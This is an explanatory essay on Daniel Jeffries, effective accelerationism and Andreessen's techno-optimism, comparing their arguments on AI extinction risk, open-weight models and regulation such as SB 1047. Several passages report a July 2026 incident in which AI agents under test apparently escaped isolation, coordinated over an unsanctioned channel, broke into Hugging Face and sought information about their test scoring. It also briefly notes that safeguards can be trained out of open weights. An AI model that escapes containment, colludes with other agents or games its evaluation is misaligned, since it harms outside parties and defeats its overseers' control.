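# Daniel Jeffries and the effective accelerationist and techno-optimist movement

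## Who Jeffries is, and what the accelerationists and Andreessen claim

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and AI entrepreneur. He argues that predictions of human extinction from AI rest on guesswork, and that anyone should be free to download and alter powerful AI models. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, makes similar arguments and wants technological progress, above all in AI, to go as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen made many of the same arguments in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng share some of them. Techno-optimism is the broader view that technology has done people far more good than harm and will continue to do so. A person can hold this view without joining e/acc, so Jeffries's position needs to be described with some care.

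### Jeffries's career and interests

Jeffries came to AI from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. He recalls in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that he started working with the free operating system Linux in 1998, when recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He joined the Linux company Red Hat when it had about 1,400 employees and pitched its product to system administrators who were sure that nothing would ever displace Unix. He also worked as an administrator, repairing Windows servers, and he says their instability earned him a very good living. He draws on those years for the essay's main comparison, that the case against open AI repeats what Microsoft once said about Linux.

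He later worked at Pachyderm, a maker of data tools for machine learning, and then became Chief Intelligence Officer of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. TWIML AI's *Dan Jeffries*, a guest biography that a machine-learning podcast published while he held that job, gives the title in full at the top but shortens it in the text to "CIO", which most people would read as chief information officer. At the time, he was also managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group for companies that make AI tools. A later biography, TWIML AI's *Daniel Jeffries*, lists Stability among his former employers and calls him founder and chief executive of Kentauros AI, which works on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries*, his contributor page at an online science and technology magazine,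 lists him as head of Kentauros and still managing director of the Alliance. Both pages are undated, so they are better evidence for the order of his jobs than for his current work.

His newsletter, Future History, had reached 149 issues, according to its listing in the Reletter directory. Recent titles include "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine" and "If We Build It, Everyone Lives". He also writes a series for Freethink called "Clear Windows". Freethink presents it as an alternative to the gloom of the television drama *Black Mirror* and promises to address technology's realistic downsides. In one instalment, "Technophobia has a body count", Jeffries argues that activists publicise the harm they predict from a technology and ignore the good that people stand to lose without it.

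Jeffries has a commercial interest in the policy he argues for. He has spent much of his career at companies that give away software or models and make money from related products or services. In an interview for TWIML AI's *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It*, he discussed how to choose models for agents, stressed the importance of open source to AI, and talked about his company's new products. A small firm that builds on models gains when strong ones are free to download, and would lose if a licensing rule kept them off the market. Andreessen has the same kind of interest, but a much larger one. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which makes money when the technology companies it invests in grow. These interests don't make either man wrong, and Jeffries was promoting Linux long before he had an AI company.

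### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the reception as a mix of approval, criticism and bafflement, and Jezos later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts the dangers of AI among its main causes. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who, too, has a technology company to promote. According to Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, an admiring podcast episode, Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding the company, a "thermal computing" startup called Extropic.

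Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter another pseudonymous founder, set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a thermodynamic proposal by the physicist Jeremy England that matter under a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, life is one such arrangement, since organisms that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence is another, and works on a shorter timescale by finding patterns that help an organism get resources. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. They compete for resources, and capitalism steers resources towards the companies and states that are useful to civilisation as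 a whole. Jezos and bayeslord see capitalism itself as a form of intelligence.

From there they argue against central control, and the one piece of mathematics they lean on is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest version, suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a population and grows at a rate $w_i$, and write $\bar{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i$ for the average rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, so that $dp_i/dt = p_i(w_i - \bar{w})$, and it follows that

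$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} = \sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar{w})^2 = \mathrm{Var}(w).$$

The more the types differ in fitness, the faster average fitness rises. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators work from crude models and poor information, and that they slow society's improvement by suppressing variety to make it easier to steer. The theorem is sound, but this version assumes that growth rates stay fixed, and "fitness" in it means only how fast a type multiplies. Applied to companies or AI systems, it implies that the fast-growing ones will take over, but not that anyone will be better off as a result.

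The thermodynamic argument is even weaker as a guide to action. The laws of thermodynamics determine which changes can happen, but not how fast, and e/acc is about speed. A tendency in nature is also no reason to help it along. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made this point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. These objections don't affect the claim that no central planner knows enough to direct a complicated economy, which is much older than e/acc and doesn't depend on physics.

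The most disputed tenet concerns what comes after humans. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They think consciousness will have to move to something other than flesh to spread to the stars, and they expect people one day to see attachment to the human form as people now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. It is unclear whether they mean that human minds will be carried over into machines or that machines will simply replace them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* took the milder reading. He said he would be happy to live on as an upload (a mind copied into a computer), and he called it "literally entirely false" that Verdon does not care about consciousness. The *Notes* partly support him on consciousness. Jezos and bayeslord want the successors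 to be conscious but see no need to arrange it, because they expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this beyond the general theory.

E/accs' practical demands are mostly for government restraint. They want governments to let the market find uses for new technology, and not to over-regulate or pause it. Opposing a pause became urgent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Emad Mostaque, who founded Jeffries's former employer Stability AI, signed the letter. E/accs call people who favour such measures "decels", for decelerationists. The movement's founders have nonetheless said repeatedly that they support alignment research, the effort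 to make AI systems do what people want. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling it valuable "reliability engineering". An informal Twitter poll of e/accs found them split about evenly between left and right.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) reaches much the same conclusion from economics. He argues that growth has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He also holds that everything good follows from growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem.

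Andreessen argues that markets decide what technology is for. He relies on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that knowledge of what people need is scattered among them and never reaches a central planner. Prices carry that knowledge, and sellers who ignore it lose business to competitors. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He infers that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The estimate is an average over past inventions, so it cannot show that the next one won't harm people who neither bought nor sold it. He also says that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. This claim goes beyond the principle,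 which shows that both sides can gain from trade but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of wages.

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land, the best-known theorist of accelerationism. He argues that new technology speeds up the invention of more, and he says he believes in accelerationism, by which he means deliberately pushing this process along. In his account, the machine runs on intelligence and energy. He wants nuclear power to raise the whole world's energy use to the level of rich countries, and then to increase it a thousandfold.

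Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, among scores of other causes. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that a prevented AI would have prevented "a form of murder". This assumes that the AI could really have saved those people, that it would not have killed as many others, and that holding back a cure is as bad as killing. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, a column in Fortune, Meyer (2023) challenged the second assumption by asking about the lives that AI might end. He also asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. That question is less fair to Andreessen, because the open letter of March 2023 covered general-purpose systems, and a pause on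 those would have delayed their medical uses too.

The manifesto closes with a list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He traces them to a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation under names that include "existential risk" (in AI, the risk that advanced systems kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future), "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He is harshest on the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until its makers can show that it is safe, because he blames it for stopping civilian nuclear power. He also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (established companies shaping the rules to keep competitors out), so he is not defending every large company. Meyer thought the list dismissed every position between Andreessen's and that of AI's most extreme opponents. He is right, because someone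 who wants crash tests for self-driving cars is practising risk management, and the manifesto does not allow for that position.

Meyer also called the text an "effective-accelerationist manifesto", and he had reason to. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with the handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and also includes Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith and Land. Like Jezos and bayeslord, he describes the market as a form of intelligence. He had also put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. But he never uses the movement's name in the essay, and he leaves out its most radical idea, a thermodynamic will of the universe. He says that the techno-capital machine may be the most pro-human thing there is, that machines work for us, and that people will always be the masters of technology. He looks forward to 50 billion people or more. Jezos and bayeslord would call this anthropocentric. Andreessen also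 wants America and its allies to be strong, while the *Notes* end with a daydream about an archipelago of competing online states.

### LeCun, Ng and the standing of the movement in 2026

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta for about a decade and left around the end of 2025 to start his own company. He has long defended open models and dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, and taught many of today's engineers machine learning. He now runs an education company and a fund that starts AI businesses, and also campaigns for open models. Neither man is on record as adopting the accelerationist label, and Andreessen did not include either in his list of patron saints. The New Atlantis names Andreessen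 and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among the movement's sympathisers, but does not name LeCun or Ng.

E/acc's quarrels, and perhaps the movement itself, have since come closer to political power. After the presidential election of 2024, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump over the Pentagon with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". E/acc also opposes effective altruism, but the post is weak evidence that the department has adopted e/acc, since a government can dislike effective altruists for its own reasons and the caption doesn't mention free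 energy or the succession of machines. The movement has always been a loose collection of accounts, and anyone can join by adding "e/acc" to their profile.

### Argument, policy and membership

Joining is easy, and many people agree with some of what e/accs say, so it helps to distinguish sharing an argument or a policy from belonging to the movement. Two people share an argument when they go from the same premises to the same conclusion, as Jeffries does with Andreessen when he counts the people who will die for lack of a technology. They share a policy when they want the same rule, whatever their reasons. A Linux veteran who thinks open code is safer and an investor who wants his companies left alone can oppose the same bill and agree on little else. A person joins the movement by adopting its name, as Andreessen did, or by professing the doctrine that distinguishes it from ordinary enthusiasm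 for technology.

A person can share Andreessen's optimism without endorsing his manifesto. Meyer wrote that he was "all for techno-optimism" and craved the abundance that Andreessen describes, but he granted the manifesto "a grain of truth" and spent most of his column attacking it. Using the accelerationists' vocabulary is also poor evidence of sharing their views. One issue of Jeffries's newsletter is titled "American Decel", and "decel" is the accelerationists' own insult, but plenty of people in technology picked the word up from Twitter without reading anything about dissipative adaptation.

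## Why Jeffries rejects AI doom, and how his reasons compare with Andreessen's and LeCun's

Jeffries, Andreessen and LeCun all think AI will not wipe people out, but for different reasons. Jeffries argues that earlier panics about technology came to nothing, that people invent their probabilities of doom, that systems become safe only through use, and that delay leads to deaths. Late in 2023 he wrote on Twitter that LeCun had become "the Voltaire of AI", a clear thinker among "chicken littles" who want central control of the technology. LeCun thanked him and said that he sadly had little in common with Voltaire, in a post collected in *Yann LeCun Tweets*.

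### Past panics

Around New Year 2024 Jeffries posted a Twitter thread about a technology that had faced "massive backlash in its time". It was coffee. Kings and queens, he wrote, had seen coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and he thought the story would sound familiar to anyone following the battles over AI. LeCun passed the thread on with the remark "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". At about the same time he asked his followers for their "typewriter P(doom) number", after someone who claimed in 1955 that abolishing typewriters would lessen the threat of war. (A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.)

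In *Technophobia has a body count*, Jeffries draws a general rule from such stories. He lists scribes who smashed printing presses in the 1450s, a painter who declared painting dead when he saw an early photograph, and the fear in the 1920s that robots would take all the jobs. He writes that people always say this time is different, but "Every time, it's a rerun." He assumes that the earlier fears were wrong and that the fear of AI is like them.

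Andreessen put the point more carefully in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). At about the same time, LeCun was dismissing the same fears in Paris, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). Andreessen wrote that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, but he granted that many technologies have also done harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He relied for his history on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about new inventions. Feifer (2018), who worked on the archive's podcast, also allowed that today's critics could yet prove right, but wrote that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". His evidence for this is skewed, because he and his collaborator studied warnings about "innovations now taken for granted", which leaves out leaded petrol,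 asbestos and anything else that people gave up because the warnings were right.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the coffee thread in the spring of 2024. He compared it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. A single example is almost no evidence if the person offering it went looking for it. Alexander also pointed out that people worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin until these had hurt many people. Anyone who wants to use history as a guide must show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has counted.

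A fair count would be hard, because a warning that people act on can later look like a false alarm. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the ozone layer and the Y2K bug as examples. Another reader thought the coffee argument worked against important people who know little about a technology, but not against Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI and now fear it. They are more like the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it.

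Coffee is an awkward example in any case, because one of the fears about it had some basis. In 1511 an official in Mecca pressed a group of scholars to ban it partly because it encouraged people to gather, according to Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal*, and Alexander notes that coffee-house organising did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. *The doomers were right*, an October 2025 essay by algon33, gives other examples of fears that came true, such as machines putting textile workers out of work and books weakening the habit of memorising long poems. But algon33 also thinks that most of these changes were worth it, which helps Jeffries a little, because people can foresee a harm correctly and still be wrong to stop the technology.

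That consolation doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. Nobody would be left to record that a warning had been right either, so a list of past predictions of human extinction will show only failures, however large the risks were at the time. The history of panics is a good reason to ask for more than alarm, but it can't show how dangerous AI is, which Jeffries thinks nobody can know.

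### Invented probabilities and circular reasoning

In his essay on open source, Jeffries writes that people who put a number on the chance of AI killing everyone base it on "nothing more than a feeling". He attributes an estimate of 95 per cent to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. But the remark he quotes describes a debate among alignment researchers about whether the figure is closer to 20 or to 95 per cent. Jeffries says neither number comes from a formula or statistical model, and he considers them no more real than a made-up probability of aliens invading tomorrow.

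He is right that nobody can work from a frequency, because AI has never driven a species extinct. But people make estimates without frequencies all the time, for example when they bet on an election or judge whether a war will break out. Such an estimate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. It can still rest on evidence, and there is a rule for how new evidence should change it. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that people will lose control of AI with catastrophic results, and $E$ some new evidence. Bayes' rule gives

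$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on $H$ by how many times likelier the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Probabilities of 20 and 95 per cent correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of 76. If specialists who have read the same research can disagree by that much, the research doesn't settle the matter, and Jeffries has good reason to distrust anyone who quotes a precise figure.

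Still, people can use evidence, and not only feelings, to estimate the risk. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring worked. This is a long way from killing anyone. But suppose, for illustration, that such an incident is twice as likely if people are going to lose control of AI as it is if they are not. Someone who had put the risk at 5 per cent should then raise it to about 9.5 per cent, and someone who had put it at 0.1 per cent should raise it to 0.2 per cent. Jeffries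 could dispute the factor of two, and he could point out that the two people still disagree.

Jeffries's charge of circular reasoning draws on the Münchhausen trilemma, a sceptical argument that any chain of reasons must go on forever, loop back to something already assumed, or stop at a bare assertion. Jeffries finds all three faults in the case for doom. But the trilemma applies to every belief, including the belief that AI is safe, so it can't show that one belief is worse founded than another. Jeffries himself sums up the case for doom as the idea that intelligence and niceness don't always go together, so people should take no chances until they can guarantee that AI will do what they want. That argument isn't circular, though a critic can reject its premise or its demand for a guarantee.

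A better version of the complaint is that people who predict doom don't say what would prove them wrong. Andreessen asked in 2023 what their testable hypothesis was. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they want to engage with their critics but find no standard argument to answer. One reader replied that it is unfair to insist on empirical evidence alone. Nobody can run the final test of an extinction forecast, but people can test the steps leading to it, such as the claim that capable agents will get round controls when this helps them reach a goal. The July break-in is evidence for that claim, and years of well-behaved agents would have been evidence against it.

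Jeffries prefers not to engage with the other side. He compares them to someone screaming that the sky is made of ice cream, and calls their thinking cult-like. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports similar language from LeCun and the researcher François Chollet. But Jeffries relies on probabilities himself. He writes that "AI is a risk worth taking", and compares it with driving, which he says carries a 1 in 93 chance of death over a lifetime. Whether a risk is worth taking depends on its size, so nobody can call this one worth taking if the chance of extinction could be anything from one in a million to one in two. Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the assumption that whatever is uncertain will turn out fine.

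### Safety through use

Jeffries makes a stronger case when he argues that nobody can make AI safe without releasing it to the public. As soon as OpenAI put ChatGPT online, users found ways round its rules and posted its mistakes, and the company used what they posted to improve the model and its guardrails. OpenAI's biggest fear about GPT-3, an earlier model, was that people would use it for political disinformation, but Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the most common malicious use was advertising spam. Jeffries adds that OpenAI hadn't foreseen the good uses either, and learned that people wanted help with programming only when it noticed them using the model for it. In *Technophobia has a body count*, he similarly argues that engineers made flying very safe by building planes, testing them and fixing what broke.

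These are good examples of how badly experts predict misuse. But people can learn from an error only if they survive it and notice it. Investigators can study an air crash because it kills a few hundred people at most and the rest of the world carries on. Jeffries never explains why the worst mistakes with AI would be similarly limited.

LeCun does offer a reason, which is that he expects AI to progress gradually. In posts from late 2023 on Hugging Face, he wrote that superhuman AI "will not be an event". He expected engineers to first build systems that learn how the world works as baby animals do, and later build systems that pursue objectives within guardrails. In a dispute on Twitter, he called a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to overwhelming ability, "utterly impossible". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* understood him to mean that the problem looks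 manageable, so people should push ahead and reconsider if things look bleak. The commenter partly sympathized, but thought "utterly impossible" was too strong even for a very unlikely event. If LeCun is right, dangerous systems will make small mistakes before they can make large ones, and Jeffries's method can work.

OpenAI ran ChatGPT and GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could watch for misuse, block the people responsible and replace the model whenever it liked. A developer who releases a model's parameters for anyone to download will hear about more faults and can publish a better version, but can't recall copies of the old one. So the examples support public use more clearly than they support the open release Jeffries wants.

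The break-in of July 2026 partly supports Jeffries, because people survived it and METR's investigators could learn from it. But he writes as if developers could choose between keeping a system in the lab and releasing it into the world. The break-in happened during a test, and agents that were supposed to be isolated harmed an outside company.

Jeffries is least fair to his opponents when he says they want to make AI "absolutely 100% safe". The signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked for a temporary pause, not a guarantee of safety. Jeffries himself accepts some precautions. He thinks developers of self-driving cars should meet a higher standard of risk assessment, because cars can kill people. His real disagreement with his more moderate opponents is over whether the most powerful general models should meet that higher standard too.

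### The cost of delay

*Technophobia has a body count* is mostly about people who died because a technology came late or never came. Jeffries blames activists and regulators for stopping the growth of nuclear power in the United States, President Bush's funding restrictions for delaying stem-cell treatments, and opponents of genetically modified crops for holding up Golden Rice, which could prevent blindness in children who lack vitamin A. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress* also blames campaigners for delaying Golden Rice by decades.

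He wrongly credits America's reactors with preventing 1.8 million premature deaths since 1971. The 2013 study behind that number, by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, gave it for nuclear power worldwide. His estimate that two or three times as many reactors would have prevented another two to four million deaths is therefore probably much too high, though coal has still killed far more people than nuclear power. These cases also differ from AI because scientists could estimate the harm from a reactor accident or a new strain of rice reasonably well, and so could compare it with the harm from delay.

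For AI, Jeffries's main example is driving. He writes that human drivers kill 1.35 million people a year, and that AI might cut this by half or down to a quarter. A cut to a quarter would save about 1.01 million lives a year. Andreessen makes the same kind of argument when he says that slowing AI costs lives, but neither man compares the lives lost with the risk that a delay might avoid. The comparison is simple enough to make, and the calculation here is the author's own. Suppose a delay of one year costs $D$ lives and lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta$. With $N$ people alive, it saves $\Delta N$ lives on average, so it breaks even when

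$$\Delta=\frac{D}{N}=\frac{0.75\times 1.35\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}}\approx 0.00012,$$

or about 0.012 percentage points. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,100, it saves more lives than it costs. Roads are only one of the benefits Jeffries expects, so this may be too hard on him. But roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, and even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, the break-even figure would be only about 0.7 percentage points. Both figures count only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay in return for a smaller reduction in risk.

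Jeffries could answer that a delay might not reduce the risk at all. If people learn to make AI safe only by using it, they will know little more after a year's pause than they did before, and less careful developers may have caught up in the meantime. The delay would then do harm without any benefit to offset it. His fourth argument therefore depends on his third, and works only if researchers could do little useful safety work on the models they already have.

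A pause on the most powerful general models also needn't slow down self-driving cars, as one of Jeffries's own stories shows. He describes "a kid with no machine learning background" who built a self-driving car in his garage, and then a system that could convert hundreds of other models of car. Jeffries says the inventor didn't need to work at OpenAI. He didn't need OpenAI's next model either, so a rule limited to the most expensive models would not have stopped him, though a rule covering all AI research would have.

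### Where the three men differ

LeCun relies most on technical claims about language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He has said that they help with coding "even though they really can't plan". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed what AI systems still need: mental models of the world learned from the senses, consistent memory and the ability to plan. In April 2026 he was still telling audiences that "AI sucks" and that language models fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what happened in July, when hundreds of agents built on language models worked together to break into the company Hugging Face. LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on machines being unable to plan. He says intelligence doesn't bring a wish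 to dominate, or Einstein and Gödel would have been rich and powerful. But the agents in July attacked Hugging Face without showing a wish to dominate anyone.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is code that people build, own and control. He says it has no aims of its own and will no more come alive than a toaster will. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, instead imagines a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and announces that it is a hammer. Clark is optimistic that people can make AI work for them but writes that "success isn't certain". Andreessen's argument is wrong whether or not AI is conscious, because a system can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program does this when it tries to win, and the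 agents in July did it when they went after information about their scores that nobody had told them to get.

Jeffries relies on neither claim. He calls AI models "digital minds", which Andreessen is unlikely to do, and he expects an "intelligence revolution" without saying that language models are a dead end. Progress that undermines LeCun's argument therefore does little damage to his, as long as people have time to find and correct one generation's mistakes before the next arrives. The need to find mistakes is a reason to give many people access to AI. But e/accs want to go as fast as possible, and the need for time to correct mistakes is a reason not to. Jeffries also argues that delay does harm, which is a reason to hurry. He never says what should happen when the two arguments conflict.

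## Open models and regulation: the case Jeffries shares with Ng, LeCun and Andreessen

Jeffries thinks people find the faults in AI systems by using them, and he wants as many people as possible to have the chance. He makes the full case in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. The piece dates from the autumn of 2023, since it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released that autumn, and Jeremy Malcolm (2023) had replied by 31 October to a copy forwarded to the mailing list nettime.

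Much of what Jeffries defends as "open source" is the release of open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking its maker. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with what people need to study and rebuild it, such as the training code and details of the data.

### The lesson of Linux

Jeffries writes that in the 1990s and early 2000s, Microsoft's leaders called Linux "communism" and "cancer", and experienced administrators believed that only proprietary systems could be secure. Linux now runs every major cloud service and almost every supercomputer, and Microsoft makes money from it through its own cloud business. He concludes that Microsoft would have wrecked its own future revenue if it had defeated Linux. He thinks AI companies and people who fear extinction are repeating the mistake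 when they say that only trusted experts can handle powerful models.

He adds that open source is the basis of 90 per cent of the world's software, a figure that Lambert and Xu (2026) repeat in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. A nettime member who signs as lynx (2023) replied that companies adopted open source because it saved them money, which doesn't make it good. Google, for instance, built Android on Linux, and lynx regards Android as a surveillance system. The objection is fair, since wide use doesn't show that something is safe. But the history of open source is evidence against the claim that publishing a technology always makes it less secure.

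Jeffries explains the security of open software by comparing it with cryptography. Governments protect their secrets with published algorithms so that more mathematicians can look for weaknesses, and the United States is choosing its defences against quantum computers in the same way. He argues that when many programmers can read a piece of software, one is likely to spot a flaw and another can fix it.

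Jeffries also questions whether companies can be trusted to guard closed models. He cites Equifax, which leaked the personal information of about half of Americans and remained one of the three firms that hold their credit records. He says trust in an organisation can't be permanent, because the people who earned it leave and others replace them. He also says hackers can steal a model from behind a corporate firewall.

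Equifax is a good example of a gatekeeper that failed and stayed in place, but a poor argument for publishing weights. The leak did lasting harm because nobody could get the records back. A thief who posts stolen model weights online makes them public just as an open developer does, so the danger of theft is a reason for better security, not for publishing first.

A better example came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched two models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. Customers lost access even though Anthropic objected to the order. A business running an open model on its own computers could have kept using it.

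### Who gains from regulation

Jeffries suspects that some of the people asking for AI rules want to keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. He accuses the founder of Inflection AI, a company with 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, of wanting to outlaw advanced open-source work. He says the founder and other leading figures favour licences because small rivals would struggle to get them.

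Andreessen had made the same argument a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using a theory from economists who studied Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe the technology poses an existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. LeCun agreed about the danger of regulatory capture, and in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* he called it "incredibly arrogant" of leading companies to claim that only they could develop AI safely.

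The theory fits the opponents of regulation just as well. Professors who sincerely want open research can be the Baptists, and investors in AI start-ups can be the bootleggers. Andreessen accepts that he has to answer the arguments on their merits, though he soon goes back to questioning motives. The big companies also haven't behaved as the theory predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the camp fought hardest. They may have preferred another rule, but they didn't use this one to get rid of their smaller rivals. The theory is most convincing on cost, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and safety tests, but lawmakers can deal with that by exempting small developers.

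### Where the comparison with Linux breaks down

A reader commenting under Jeffries's essay pointed out that a model is an opaque set of weights, and that few developers release the code and data behind it. They compared such a model to a free compiler released only as a binary, which people can use but can't build themselves. A programmer can fix Linux by finding the faulty line in its source code and rewriting it, but nobody can read through a model's billions of weights and find the ones that make it good at hacking.

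Jeffries's partial answer is that open-source researchers lead the work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Outsiders who have the weights can trace a model's internal workings and retrain it, which they can't do through a company's website. But a researcher who finds a dangerous ability can't be sure of removing it, or of getting other people to use the repaired version.

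One problem with relying on repairs is that Jeffries can't assume everyone who downloads a model will want them. Linux became safer because its users wanted the repairs: a security hole endangers the people who run Linux, so they have good reason to install the fix. A model's skill at breaking into computers endangers other people, and a criminal who wants that skill will keep the old copy.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from open models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model to hack even if its maker trained it not to, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). Ng concedes that there is no known defence against this, but points out that people also get round the safeguards of closed models with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. However, a company that runs its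 own model can block a new jailbreak or close the user's account.

A developer also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Malcolm welcomed Jeffries's essay but thought it left out one of the biggest obstacles to open-source AI, people's disgust at the use of generative AI to make sexual images of children. Bengio later described an open model that people were using to produce such material on a huge scale, against its developer's terms of use, and wrote that "we can never go back".

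Defenders of open models answer that a ban would take the models only from people who obey it. Criminals would still get models from abroad, and the people defending computer systems would have worse tools than the people attacking them. This argument is stronger than the comparison with Linux because it works even if open models are dangerous. But it depends on somebody else releasing an equally good model, which is likely for most models but not for the best one. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, so a company that published the weights of a leading model would make its capabilities openly available about six months sooner.

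### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the biggest legislative test of these arguments. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks, run basic safety tests and be able to shut the models down. They could also have been liable if somebody used a model to do damage on the scale of $500 million.

Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, argues that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. An electric motor, for example, is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay whenever someone misused a motor, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Ng concludes that regulators should set rules for blenders and ban certain bombs. In The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, LeCun similarly accepts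 regulating products but not research and development.

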